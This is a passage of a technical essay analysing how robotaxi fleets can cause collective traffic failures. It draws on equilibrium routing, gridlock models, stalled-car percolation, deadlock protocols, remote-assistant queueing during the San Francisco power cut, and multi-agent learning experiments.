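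Having only some cars follow the report is an easy partial remedy. If nine cars in ten repeat the previous wave's choice and one in ten follows the report, the split swings between 526 and 474, and the average trip stays within a second of 15 minutes. A central server can do better still, because it has a record of where it just sent its cars before they slow traffic. It has no such record for a rival server's cars. *Improving City Mobility through Gridlock Control* (Daganzo, 2005) compares human drivers who try to guess one another's routes to poker players, and two rival servers would be in much the same position.

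The example is exaggerated because it assumes that all the cars make the same trip and react to the same report at the same time. A fleet's trips usually start and end all over a city. The example is most realistic when a concert ends or when cars return to a depot together.

### One operator or several

An operator with many cars breaks Wardrop's assumption that each decision-maker has a negligible effect on traffic, and this can reduce travel times. In the example of the ring road and the direct road, one operator might run 300 of the 1,000 cars and want to minimise their total travel time. If it sends all 300 by the direct road, everyone needs 20 minutes. Its best choice is to send 150 by the ring road, which cuts the time on the direct road to 17 minutes and the fleet's average to 18.5. The other 700 drivers gain more than the fleet's passengers do on average, because they all use the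 direct road.

A planner acting in the public interest would send all 300 cars by the ring road. The direct road would then take 14 minutes, and the average over all 1,000 cars would be 15.8 minutes instead of 17.45. The fleet's own passengers would still need 20 minutes, so an operator has little reason to choose this routing voluntarily. Empty cars, which account for nearly half of Waymo's miles, are an exception, because an operator could send many of them the long way round without delaying customers much. For the same reason, an operator that counts only its passengers' time has no incentive to keep empty cars off busy streets.

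*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) analyses the case where a planner routes the automated cars for the public good and human drivers then respond selfishly. In one strategy, the planner calculates the best flow of all traffic on every road and distributes its own cars in the same proportions. With affine delays, this gives a bound on the price of anarchy that depends only on the automated share and on how differently the two types of car use road space, though for some combinations of the two the method gives no bound.

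Part of the original problem returns when operators compete. Suppose several operators split the 1,000 cars equally, and each minimises its own fleet's total travel time given what the others do.

| Operators | Cars on the ring road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 333 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 200 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Very many | Almost none | 20.0 |

A monopolist reaches the system optimum because every delay it causes falls on its own cars. With more operators, more of the delay each one causes falls on other operators' cars. This is only one example, but it suggests that several fleets could need a common rule even if each routes its cars sensibly.

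The table assumes that operators care only about average travel time. An operator that competes for riders might refuse to send half its passengers on a longer trip, particularly if that speeds up a rival's cars. Its dispatch software may also be minimising waiting time or empty miles, and then neither of Wardrop's states describes the fleet's behaviour. A certifier would need to know what each operator's software minimises.

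### The point at which a district gridlocks

Route-choice models assume that a road can carry any number of cars, with additional cars only slowing traffic. They leave out that real streets fill up, after which fewer cars get through. Lazar and colleagues list this omission among the limits of their model. Daganzo doubted that planners could fix the problem by adding detail. For a city of a million people, a detailed model of a two-hour rush needs about 240,000 numbers to specify how many people travel between each origin and destination in each five-minute period. Highly congested networks can also be chaotic, so slight changes in those numbers can drastically change the result.

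He proposed ignoring individual routes and counting the vehicles in a district, a number he called the *accumulation*. When there are few vehicles, adding more increases the number of trips that finish each hour. Beyond some level, the vehicles get in one another's way and fewer trips finish, until at the *jam accumulation* nothing moves.

Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008), in *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, tested the idea in about ten square kilometres of central Yokohama. They used data from December 2001, collected by 500 fixed detectors and 140 taxis with satellite positioning. When they plotted flow against density, readings from a single detector were scattered, but the averages over all detectors followed one clear curve. A weekday and a weekend day fell on the same curve although their traffic was quite different. A curve relating a district's average flow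 to its vehicle density is called a *macroscopic fundamental diagram*. In Yokohama, flow peaked when the average speed was about 13 km/h. The number of trips finishing per hour was proportional to the total distance vehicles drove per hour, at about one trip for every 2.3 km driven inside the area.

An invented district shows how such a curve produces gridlock. Let *n* be the number of vehicles in it and *N* the jam accumulation, and suppose that trips finish at a rate of

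4*G*(*n*/*N*)(1 − *n*/*N*) per hour,

where *G*, the district's capacity, is 10,000 trips an hour. The rate is zero when the district is empty or jammed and reaches *G* when it is half full. If 9,000 trips start each hour, *n* is steady when 9,000 also finish, which happens when *n*/*N* = (1 ± √(1 − 9,000/10,000))/2. The solutions are 34% and 66% of the jam accumulation.

At 34% the district is stable. If a few hundred extra vehicles arrive, trips finish faster than they start, and the number of vehicles, *n*, falls back. The district can recover in this way from any level below 66%. Above 66%, each additional vehicle reduces the rate at which trips finish, so vehicles accumulate ever faster until nothing moves. The gap between the two levels depends strongly on demand.

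| Trips starting per hour | Stable level | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15% | 85% |
| 9,000 | 34% | 66% |
| 9,900 | 45% | 55% |

Robotaxis could push a district past the tipping point by adding vehicles or by reducing the district's capacity. If the district jams at 10,000 vehicles and 9,000 trips start each hour, about 3,200 extra vehicles would push it past that point. At Waymo's average density in Los Angeles, an area the size of the Yokohama district would have about 29 Waymo cars, so present fleets are far too small to do this by numbers alone unless the district is already close to its limit.

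Reducing capacity seems the more likely way, because a single stopped car in a live lane can hold up a whole street. If stopped cars cut *G* by 5%, the tipping point falls from 66% to about 61%. If they cut it by more than 10%, *G* drops below the 9,000 trips that start each hour, so the district no longer has a steady level and fills up from any starting point.

The district takes time to fill up, though. Suppose it is at its stable level when it loses 15% of its capacity. With a jam accumulation of 10,000 vehicles, it takes nearly four and a half hours to reach 66%, the level beyond which it would not recover even if all the stopped cars left. A two-hour rush would be over by then. With a 30% loss, it takes less than an hour and a half. Using measurements from the district, a certifier could do this kind of calculation to decide how quickly an operator must clear its stopped cars.

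Daganzo proposes holding vehicles outside the district whenever it is more than about half full (the threshold in the example) and letting them in only as others leave. Cities can do this with traffic lights at the district's edge. A fleet's dispatch software could do it for its own cars by keeping empty ones parked.

The single curve is the weakest part of the model. Geroliminis and Daganzo's theory requires congestion to be spread evenly over the district and demand to change slowly. *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic* warns against expecting a well-defined curve everywhere, and identifies how vehicles are distributed over the network as a key condition. In a simulation described in *The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity* (2011), flow was steady below 30 vehicles per kilometre. At 40 and above,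 it declined over time even though the number of vehicles stayed the same, so no fixed curve existed. Above 70, most runs gridlocked within two hours.

Street layout and drivers' turns also affect gridlock. *Analysis of traffic statics and dynamics in a signalized double-ring network* (2015) models two connected loops of road. Gridlock can persist when few cars turn from one loop into the other, but when many do, it is unstable and a small disturbance can free it. A large fleet whose routing penalises turns might therefore make gridlock harder to clear, though a two-loop model is too simple to establish this.

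*Slower but Faster* (2026) compares signal-controlled junctions with a design that lets traffic organise itself without signals. On one simulated network, the new design gave the highest speeds for a given number of vehicles. On a rewired version of that network, rings of circulating traffic blocked one another, and the simulator had to remove about 1,350 jammed vehicles per run, compared with 263 under traffic-responsive signals. The relationship between speed and number of vehicles measured in one district may therefore not apply to another.

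A fleet can break both of the theory's conditions within minutes. Dispatch may send many cars to one venue, which makes the congestion uneven. When many cars stop for a shared cause, the curve changes, because the streets lose capacity while the vehicles are still on them. The invented example represents this loss as a lower *G*, but where the cars stop probably matters as much as how many stop.

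### Stalled cars that cut a city into pieces

*Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017) models hackers disabling every connected automated car at the same moment. The model depends only on the cars stopping, so it applies equally to a bad software update. It simulates a straight, three-lane road one kilometre long, where cars that leave the end re-enter at the start. Automated cars had a response time of 0.1 seconds, against 2 seconds for human drivers, which raised peak flow by nearly 20% when all the cars were automated.

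When half the cars were automated and all of those stopped, peak flow fell by nearly 60% and dense traffic halted completely. Flow dropped sharply once disabled cars made up more than 10 to 20% of the total. Automating that share of cars had not yet improved traffic much, so in this model the risk appears at a lower level of automation than the benefit does.

Whether stalled cars block a road depends on their positions. Drivers can change lanes to get round one stalled car, but they cannot pass a row that covers every lane. Physicists call the formation of such a barrier *percolation*. Unlike an ordinary jam, which builds up gradually as more cars arrive, it closes the road as soon as the cars stop.

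In Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, the same four researchers derived a formula for the probability of such a barrier. Two stalled cars in adjacent lanes leave no room to pass between them if their centres are less than *s* = 14 metres apart, measured along the road. If both stop at random places on a road of length *L*, the probability of this is *q* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*), or 2.8% for one kilometre. With ρ stalled cars per kilometre in each of ℓ lanes, the probability that the road is impassable is

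*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(ℓ−1))^((*L*ρ)^ℓ).

The last exponent counts the combinations of one stalled car from each lane. A two-lane kilometre with one stalled car per lane has one such pair, and *P* is 2.8%. With six per lane there are 36 pairs, and *P* is about 64%. On a three-lane road with six per lane, *P* is 15%, because three cars have to line up instead of two.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan and checked which junctions a driver could still reach. Below about 10 stalled vehicles per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the network broke into pieces of similar size, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell steeply. Above 20, nearly every street was impassable. The critical figure of 13 is about 10% of the vehicles that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of those present in intermediate traffic.

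In simulation, more than 95% of Manhattan's streets stayed open with 2,500 vehicles stalled across the borough. Waymo's San Francisco fleet is about half that size and covers more than ten times the area. No current robotaxi fleet could break up a city's street network by stalling. Local disruption is more plausible, since in one simulated case 2,500 stalled vehicles blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

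The formula also fails for single-lane streets (ℓ = 1). As the researchers acknowledge, their model closes all of these streets at any density above zero. One stalled car for every fifty streets is enough to close them all, so the model exaggerates the damage at the low densities relevant to today's fleets.

A real fleet also violates the assumption that cars stall at random positions. Vivek and colleagues left junctions out of the city model after estimating that random stalls would block only about one junction in Manhattan. In the San Francisco power cut, dark traffic lights caused Waymo's cars to stop, so they stopped at junctions. A car stopped in the middle of a junction can obstruct two streets at once, so a model that places stalled cars at random would considerably understate the harm.

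Other assumptions exaggerate the disruption. Stalled vehicles are assumed to stop wherever they are, although a robotaxi that still works may be able to pull over. They also stay there permanently, with no remote staff to restart them or crews to retrieve them. On the other hand, traffic slows well before the streets become impassable. When Vivek and colleagues added moving traffic to a Manhattan-like grid, they saw ordinary jams at densities below the threshold. On a busy network, gridlock could therefore occur long before the stalled cars form barriers.

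Both papers propose dividing the vehicles among separate communication networks, so that one attack cannot reach them all. The suggested number is ten in the 2017 paper and twenty in the 2019 paper. With twenty networks, each containing 5% of the connected vehicles, the chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network stays below 10% if hackers get into one of them. An operator could apply the same idea to software by updating one part of its fleet at a time. Dividing the fleet doesn't help against causes that all the groups share, such as a citywide power cut.

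## Models of vehicles waiting for one another or for remote help

Many stopped robotaxis work properly and would drive on if the car ahead moved or a remote assistant answered. A model that treats them as fixed obstacles leaves out why they are stopped. Two older theories apply to these cars with little change. More than fifty years ago, computer scientists worked out the logic of programs that wait for one another, and telephone engineers had already developed the mathematics of queues for a limited staff.

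### Four cars at a junction

A hypothetical junction has no traffic lights and has room for four cars, one in each quarter. Traffic drives on the right. Four cars arrive at the same moment from the four directions, all going straight on, and each pulls into the first quarter on its path.

| Car heading | Occupies | Needs next | Car in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | South-east quarter | North-east quarter | Westbound |
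| West | North-east quarter | North-west quarter | Southbound |
| South | North-west quarter | South-west quarter | Eastbound |
| East | South-west quarter | South-east quarter | Northbound |

A *wait-for graph* has an arrow from each car to the car it is waiting for. Here the arrows run from the northbound car to the westbound car, then to the southbound car, then to the eastbound car, and back to the northbound car. A closed loop like this means deadlock if each car needs one particular space, but if one of them could steer around the obstacle instead, it only means that deadlock is possible.

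In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman described four conditions that hold in every deadlock. *Mutual exclusion* means only one user can have a resource at a time, just as only one car can occupy a quarter of the junction. *Hold and wait* means each car keeps the quarter it has while it waits for the next. *No preemption* means nobody can take a quarter away from the car in it. *Circular wait* means the cars are waiting for one another in a closed loop.

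Engineers need to rule out only one of the four conditions for deadlock. They cannot remove mutual exclusion, because two cars cannot occupy the same space. Many countries' traffic laws target hold and wait by forbidding drivers to enter a marked junction until their exit is clear. Admitting at most three cars also prevents deadlock, because the empty quarter always lets one of them move. Another solution is to require only eastbound cars to reserve both their quarters before entering. Preemption would mean making a car reverse, which is possible only if no other vehicle has pulled up behind it.

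An operator could instead let deadlocks happen and then clear them. Its server would build the graph from the cars' reports, look for loops and tell one car in each loop to back up. If two cars back up and return together, they can repeat the manoeuvre forever, which computer scientists call *livelock*. Late reports can also make the server detect a loop that no longer exists. Human-driven cars send no reports, so the graph will be missing part of any loop that includes one.

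Loops can be much longer than four cars. If queues fill all the streets around a city block, and the first car in each queue is waiting to turn into the next street, dozens of cars form a single loop. A bystander at any one corner would see an ordinary queue.

### What a proof of safety leaves open

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car boxed in on all sides can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it, so no design can promise that a car will never be in an accident. RSS instead aims for a car that never *causes* an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If everyone on the road followed the rules, there would be no accidents.

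The RSS rules define safe distances. As a rough example, suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 14 metres. The car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs about 36 metres to stop and must stay at least 22 metres back. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to prove that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other, and translated the model into program code while preserving the proof.

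The safe distance shrinks as the cars slow down and is zero at a standstill, so four cars stuck in a junction comply with it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected timid driving to block traffic, so they designed the rules to leave room for agile driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. Because assertive driving is only permitted, the rules do not oblige a stuck car to move.

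### A protocol that also guarantees progress

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol with proofs of both safety and liveness. The cars move in steps on a grid of streets, and each always keeps a backup plan of braking as hard as possible until it stops.

At every step, a car first picks its preferred move using a ranked list of ten requirements. Cars further ahead on the same street go first. If a car's preferred lane change conflicts with another car's move, the two compare *tokens*. A car gains a token at each step in which it makes no progress and loses them all when it moves forward. The car with more tokens wins, and identity numbers settle ties. The losing car has to brake or continue straight ahead.

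The safety proof proceeds step by step, like the earlier argument about cars that all respect a braking limit. At the start, every car can carry out its backup plan without hitting anything, and the protocol allows only moves that cause no collision and leave every backup plan safe. The proof holds at any traffic density. It would also hold if all the cars stopped forever, so Cai and colleagues added a second proof.

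The second proof shows that every car eventually reaches its destination. Tokens prevent a car from losing every dispute, but they cannot free cars stuck in a full loop around a city block. Cai and colleagues exclude that case by limiting the traffic. If the smallest loop in the network has *M* grid spaces outside the junctions, the number of cars *N* must satisfy

*N* < *M* − 1.

*N* counts the cars in the whole network. If the smallest block has 80 spaces around it, the theorem covers at most 78 cars, even in a city with a thousand blocks. The limit is this strict because it allows for every car in the city ending up going around the same block.

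Cai and colleagues simulated the protocol 100 times on each of three maps, with more cars than the theorem's limit allows, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. However, 100 runs without a deadlock are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a deadlock in 3% of runs. Each run also lasted only 250 steps, by which time 36% to 77% of the cars had arrived, depending on the map.

The proofs also assume that working traffic lights control every junction, that every car knows their state, and that messages about intentions and tokens always arrive intact. They also assume that streets have at most two lanes in each direction with nothing blocking them, that all the cars have the same abilities and follow the same protocol, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. A citywide power cut would break the assumption about traffic lights for all the cars at once, and even a single broken-down car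 would break the assumption about clear streets.

### One controller for all the vehicles

Warehouse operators can make such assumptions true, because one controller commands all the robots and people stay off the floor. Computer scientists call the planning problem *multi-agent path finding*. The planner gets a map and each robot's start and goal, and looks for a timetable in which no two robots are in the same place at once or swap places head-on. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor would deadlock if each took its shortest path. Under a joint timetable, one of them waits in a side bay until the other has passed.

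A valid timetable ensures liveness as well as safety, since it takes every robot to its goal. Finding one is difficult because twenty robots on a floor with 1,000 squares can stand in nearly 10^60 arrangements, too many for the planner to check. Many planners first plan for each robot alone and then revise the plans that conflict. To allow for robots running late, the controller can enforce the order in which they cross each square instead of the exact times.

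Another method needs no full timetable. Before granting a move, the controller checks that at least one sequence of moves would still let every robot finish. At the four-quarter junction, it would admit three cars and hold back the fourth. Programmers call a version of this check the *banker's algorithm*, because a careful banker also refuses a loan that could leave too little money for the other customers.

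A robotaxi operator could use either method in its own depots, where it controls nearly everything that moves, but on a public street it controls only its own cars.

### Human drivers, sensing errors and other operators

The guarantees weaken when traffic includes human drivers. A car that follows RSS can still avoid causing collisions if other drivers stay within the limits it assumes. But accidents can no longer be ruled out entirely, because that guarantee holds "when all agents comply with RSS" (*Vision Zero*, 2019). The progress guarantee of Cai and colleagues weakens more, because human drivers have no token count to compare, and some will go first however long the other car has waited.

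An autonomous vehicle must also infer the other driver's style. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) represents driving styles as levels of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary and in effect expects them to yield. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0 and plans accordingly. Two level-1 drivers at a junction could each wait, wrongly expecting the other to drive through without yielding. A human driver who waves or reverses a little can break a deadlock that would have persisted between two robotaxis.

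Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately from the driving rules, using independent sensing systems to keep the risk of a fatality as low as one in a billion hours of driving. Their main concern is an object that the car fails to detect. A car that detects an object that isn't there will stop for it, which may keep it within the collision rules but can leave it waiting for something that will never move. More cautious sensing can therefore strengthen the argument that the car is safe while weakening the argument that it will keep making progress.

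Cars from different operators can deadlock even if each operator's rule is sensible. Suppose that at a junction of two streets, company A's cars yield to whichever car has waited longer, and company B's cars yield to the car on their right. Either rule works when both cars follow it. But suppose a car from company B arrives first, and a car from company A then pulls up on its right. Company A's car yields because the other has waited longer, and company B's car yields because the other is on its right. The deadlock persists because company B's car will always have waited longer.

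A proof about one company's protocol cannot rule out deadlock between cars from different companies. The companies would need a common rule for who goes first, and tokens would need protection against cheating, since an operator could get its cars through sooner by overstating how long they had waited. Without a common rule, someone outside has to break the deadlock, usually a remote assistant in the case of driverless cars.

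### How many remote supervisors a fleet needs

In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) estimated how many remote supervisors automated cars would need while merging on motorways. They used road-sensor data from three Californian counties to reconstruct traffic on an ordinary Wednesday, 1 August 2018, in a simulator. The network had 1,097 merge points.

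A merge needed a supervisor if both the automated car and a vehicle in the lane it was joining could reach the merge point within five seconds at full acceleration. The researchers varied the share of automated cars and tested three types: cars with no connection to one another, cars that shared their planned paths, and cars that also changed lanes to let others in. The results for Los Angeles County follow.

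| Share of cars automated | Peak supervisors, unconnected cars | Average over the day, unconnected cars | Peak supervisors, cooperating cars | Peak with one supervisor per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 8.1 | 25 | 5,067 |
| 50% | 48 | 16.2 | 36 | 10,181 |
| 75% | 67 | 24.2 | 38 | 15,329 |

Sharing supervisors in this way required over 99% fewer of them than assigning one to each car. Peak demand was still several times the average, so most supervisors would be idle much of the time.

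To plan staffing for days other than the one they simulated, Hickert and colleagues used a formula that also describes how often callers find all the lines of a telephone exchange busy. If requests would keep *a* supervisors busy on average, and *k* are on duty, the share of requests that find nobody free is

*P* = (*a*^*k*/*k*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*k*/*k*!).

With *a* = 8, close to the lowest average in the table, 8 supervisors would miss 24% of requests, 16 would miss 0.5%, and 24 would miss about three in a million. Large teams benefit because individual surges tend to cancel out. Hickert and colleagues found that, for the same reason, one team for all three counties could be smaller than three separate teams combined, and that the saving grew as they required higher reliability.

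All of this depends on requests arriving independently. If a shared cause tripled the load from 8 to 24, the team of 16 would miss 39% of requests instead of 0.5%. The researchers chose a normal weekday and left unusual days to later work, so their result is evidence about routine operation. The formula also assumes that a request nobody can take immediately goes unsupervised. That assumption suits a merge, which is over in seconds, but not a robotaxi that stops and stays in the queue until it gets an answer.

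### A queue of stopped cars

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some of Waymo's cars waited in a queue for remote help. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. They then wait until someone has dealt with the request.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats both figures. For a rough model of the queue, suppose also that an assistant spends 30 seconds answering each request and that each car normally asks for help once an hour. These last two numbers are invented.

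The 70 assistants can then give 8,400 answers an hour. The fleet needs 3,000 answers an hour, which keeps 25 assistants busy. Suppose that 829 of the 3,000 cars are in an area without power. Waymo reported this number for San Francisco. The other 2,171 cars still need 18 assistants. The remaining 52 assistants can answer each car in that area about once every eight minutes. Each answer takes half a minute, so overload begins once those cars drive for less than about seven and a half minutes between requests.

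In a queue with an unlimited supply of customers, the line would then grow without end. Here a car that is already waiting cannot ask again, so the queue grows only until the stopped cars have reduced the flow of new requests to what the staff can handle. Engineers use the same model for a factory with a fixed number of machines and a few repairers. Let *T* be the minutes that a car in the dark area drives between an answer and its next request, and *R* the minutes from a request to the end of the answer. When the staff are overloaded, *R* settles where

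829/(*T* + *R*) + 2,171/(60 + *R*) = 140,

since 70 assistants give 140 answers a minute. The share of the 829 cars that are standing still is *R*/(*T* + *R*).

| Minutes of driving between requests (*T*) | Minutes from request to answer (*R*) | Cars standing still, of 829 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 300 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 510 |

If *T* falls from ten minutes to five, the number of stopped cars rises more than sevenfold. If each car requests help every three minutes of driving, the wait is nearly five minutes and about 510 of the 829 cars are stopped at any moment. Starting from an empty queue, the fleet gets most of the way to that state within ten minutes, which leaves little time to call in more staff.

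About 160 cars in areas that still have power are also standing still, because their requests join the same overloaded queue.

These figures are averages and ignore random variation, which matters mostly near the threshold. They also assume that any assistant can take any request. According to the letter, Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that type of task, and only a specialised team in the United States handles the most complex ones. Because fewer people can take a given request, overload would begin sooner.

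### What moves the threshold

An operator can shorten the queue in several ways. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, starting from the case with three minutes of driving between requests. The numbers of cars are rounded to the nearest five.

| Change | Minutes to an answer in the dark area | Cars standing there | Cars standing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 510 | 160 |
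| 105 assistants instead of 70 | 1.7 | 305 | 60 |
| Six minutes of driving between requests | 1.9 | 200 | 65 |
| Half the cars in the dark area parked off the road | 1.0 | 100 | 35 |
| Requests from elsewhere answered first | 5.0 | 515 | 20 |

Adding staff helps, but keeping up with all the requests would take about 140 assistants, twice the normal number. An operator is unlikely to pay for them all year to cover a few bad evenings. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper if the software can do it safely. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

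Removing cars works well because each car that leaves also stops sending requests for help. With three minutes of driving between requests, the 70 assistants could serve about 365 cars in the dark area without a queue. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available, add staff or move work to another centre if necessary. The operator has to act early, though, because a car that is already stuck may need an answer before it can leave.

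In the last row of the table, assistants answer the rest of the fleet first. This adds only about five stopped cars in the dark area and frees about 140 elsewhere, because one answer keeps a car moving for an hour elsewhere but for only three minutes in the dark area. If assistants always answered the dark area first, its requests would occupy all 70 of them, and cars elsewhere would get no answers. About 330 cars elsewhere would be stuck after ten minutes, and about 1,370 after an hour.

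Priority can also depend on where a car has stopped. Helping cars in the middle of junctions before those at the kerb reduces the harm the queue causes, although it doesn't shorten the queue.

Pooling staff across cities, as Hickert and colleagues recommend, looks less attractive during a shared failure because it spreads one city's overload to the others. If each area instead had its own assistants in proportion to its cars, the dark area would have 19, its cars would wait about 18 minutes, and 715 of them would be standing still. A single team that answers requests from outside the dark area first does better than either arrangement.

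Better software can make the fleet more fragile if the operator cuts staff to match. Suppose that cars normally ask for help only once every two hours and the company halves its team to 35. On an ordinary day the assistants are as busy as before. In a power cut, however, they are now overloaded when cars in the affected area drive for less than about 15 minutes between requests. With the full team, the threshold was seven and a half minutes. Waymo tells the senator that its rate of requests per mile has fallen, that it expects further improvement, and that staffing "will change accordingly". An assessor would want to know whether Waymo will have enough staff for the worst day or only for an average one.

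### Why the real request rate is unknown

Senator Markey's office asked seven operators how often people intervene. Waymo withheld the figure as confidential. It said only that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency varies.

According to an older report cited by Hickert and colleagues, Cruise's cars triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's 3,000 cars drive over four million miles a week, or about eight miles per car for every hour of the week, so one request per car per hour means one every eight miles. If Waymo's cars needed help every 2.5 miles and each answer took 30 seconds, the fleet would need 79 assistants on an ordinary day. Waymo uses about 70, so its cars must need help less often or need shorter answers.

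Waymo reported 1,593 stops over 11 hours in the area affected by the power cut, each lasting at least two minutes in a car that could not proceed without outside help. In the case with a request every three minutes of driving, the assistants would free about 106 cars a minute in the dark area, nearly all after a wait of more than two minutes, and would reach Waymo's total in about 15 minutes. Waymo's ride service ran for almost an hour after requests surged, so the real overload was probably milder than in that case, shorter, or confined to fewer cars.

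The count cannot give the actual rate because it leaves out every request answered within two minutes and includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as cars caught in congestion. It also doesn't show how long each stop lasted or how many overlapped. The 829 cars were each in the area for some part of the 11 hours, so fewer may have been there at the peak. Waymo says that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed the help it received. To replace the invented numbers, an assessor would need the time of every request and answer that evening, and the number of assistants on duty.

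## Simulations of whole fleets

The queue model of the power cut counts stopped cars but not the traffic behind them, and the gridlock model represents a whole district with a single number. A simulation can combine the two by moving each vehicle through a map of real streets. An assessor can stop 500 robotaxis at chosen junctions and see where the queues spread, or test fleets far larger than any on the road today. However, a simulation contains thousands of assumptions, too many for anyone to check by hand.

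### What each kind of simulator can represent

| Kind of simulator | What it models | Collective failures it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopic traffic simulator, such as SUMO | Each vehicle's position and speed, from simple rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes | Overloaded streets; queues that block junctions | Sensors and the fleet's real driving software |
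| Agent-based demand model, such as MATSim | Each person's trips over a day, and how people change their plans after delays | Extra traffic from new or empty trips; crowded routes | Detailed manoeuvres, such as two cars blocking each other inside a junction |
| Sensor-level simulator, such as CARLA | Camera images and vehicle physics | Why one car stops; a standoff between a few cars | City-scale traffic, because it runs too slowly |
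| Fast learned-agent simulator, such as GIGAFLOW | Many cars as moving boxes, each under a learned driving policy | Standoffs between copies of one policy | Camera images, and usually dispatch |

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between speed and realism in driving simulators. Simulators that render realistic camera images are too slow for the billions of steps that learning requires. Fast simulators skip the images and give every car exact data on the objects around it. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensors could supply such data. A car in a fast simulator therefore never stops for an object that isn't there unless the tester adds false detections.

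None of the four kinds of simulation normally includes the mobile network, the power grid or the remote staff. The tester therefore has to add by hand any event in which many vehicles stop for the same reason. The simulation then shows the consequences of that event but not how likely it is.

### Ten cars learning at once

When routing is programmed, an assessor can read its rules. Some researchers have instead let simulated cars learn their routes by *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many cars try out choices at the same time and repeat those that worked well. How well a choice works for one car depends on what the others are trying that day, so what a car learns one day may no longer hold the next.

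*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to solve by hand. Every simulated day, 22 drivers make the same trip by one of two roads. One road is shorter, but its traffic has to yield to cars from the longer road. If everyone takes the short road, nobody has to yield, and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long road, the average is 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched alone would have to wait for the others to pass. Both patterns are therefore equilibria.

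The researchers let human drivers settle into one of these patterns for 200 days, then replaced ten of them with automated cars that differed only in how they chose a road. Each algorithm had about 8,000 days to learn. The table gives average trip times in seconds over the final 100 test days, for runs that started from the equilibrium on the short road. Algorithms whose names begin with "I" train each car separately, and the others pool information during training.

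| Algorithm | Automated cars | Human drivers | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | – | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| QMIX | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| VDN | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| IQL | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| MASAC | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| ISAC | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 |

A single automated car always found the right road. With ten automated cars, five of the seven algorithms never settled on a stable choice. Their cars chose between the roads almost at random, and the average trip became 26% to 35% longer. That is worse than if everyone had taken the long road, because each car on the long road can hold up those on the short one. The other two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, found the short road, but only after about 6,000 days, or 16 years of daily trips. Some algorithms failed even with four automated cars.

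An algorithm can also converge on a poor solution. When human drivers switched roads with a probability of 10%, IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but traffic moved to the long road and the average trip rose to 70.1 seconds with IPPO and 72.3 seconds with MAPPO. Centralised versions of the two algorithms averaged 75.2 seconds from the same starting point. From the other starting point, one of them averaged 39.5 seconds, which is well below the supposed optimum and may be a reporting error.

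Psarou and colleagues conclude that learned routing could harm real traffic. They argue that existing simulators are too crude to train in, so cars would have to do some of their learning on real streets. But an operator would hardly accept 16 years of bad routes, and an ordinary navigation program would have stayed on the short road. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about testing, because a car learning alone passed every time and the failure appeared only when several learned together.

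### Learned routing on real street maps

The same group, at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, built tools for running such experiments on real maps. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that connects learning algorithms to SUMO. The user supplies a street map and a list of trips. Simulated human drivers choose routes day after day until their choices stabilise. Automated cars then replace some of these drivers, train, and finally drive 100 test days with fixed policies. Each car picks one of a few routes before it leaves and keeps to it.

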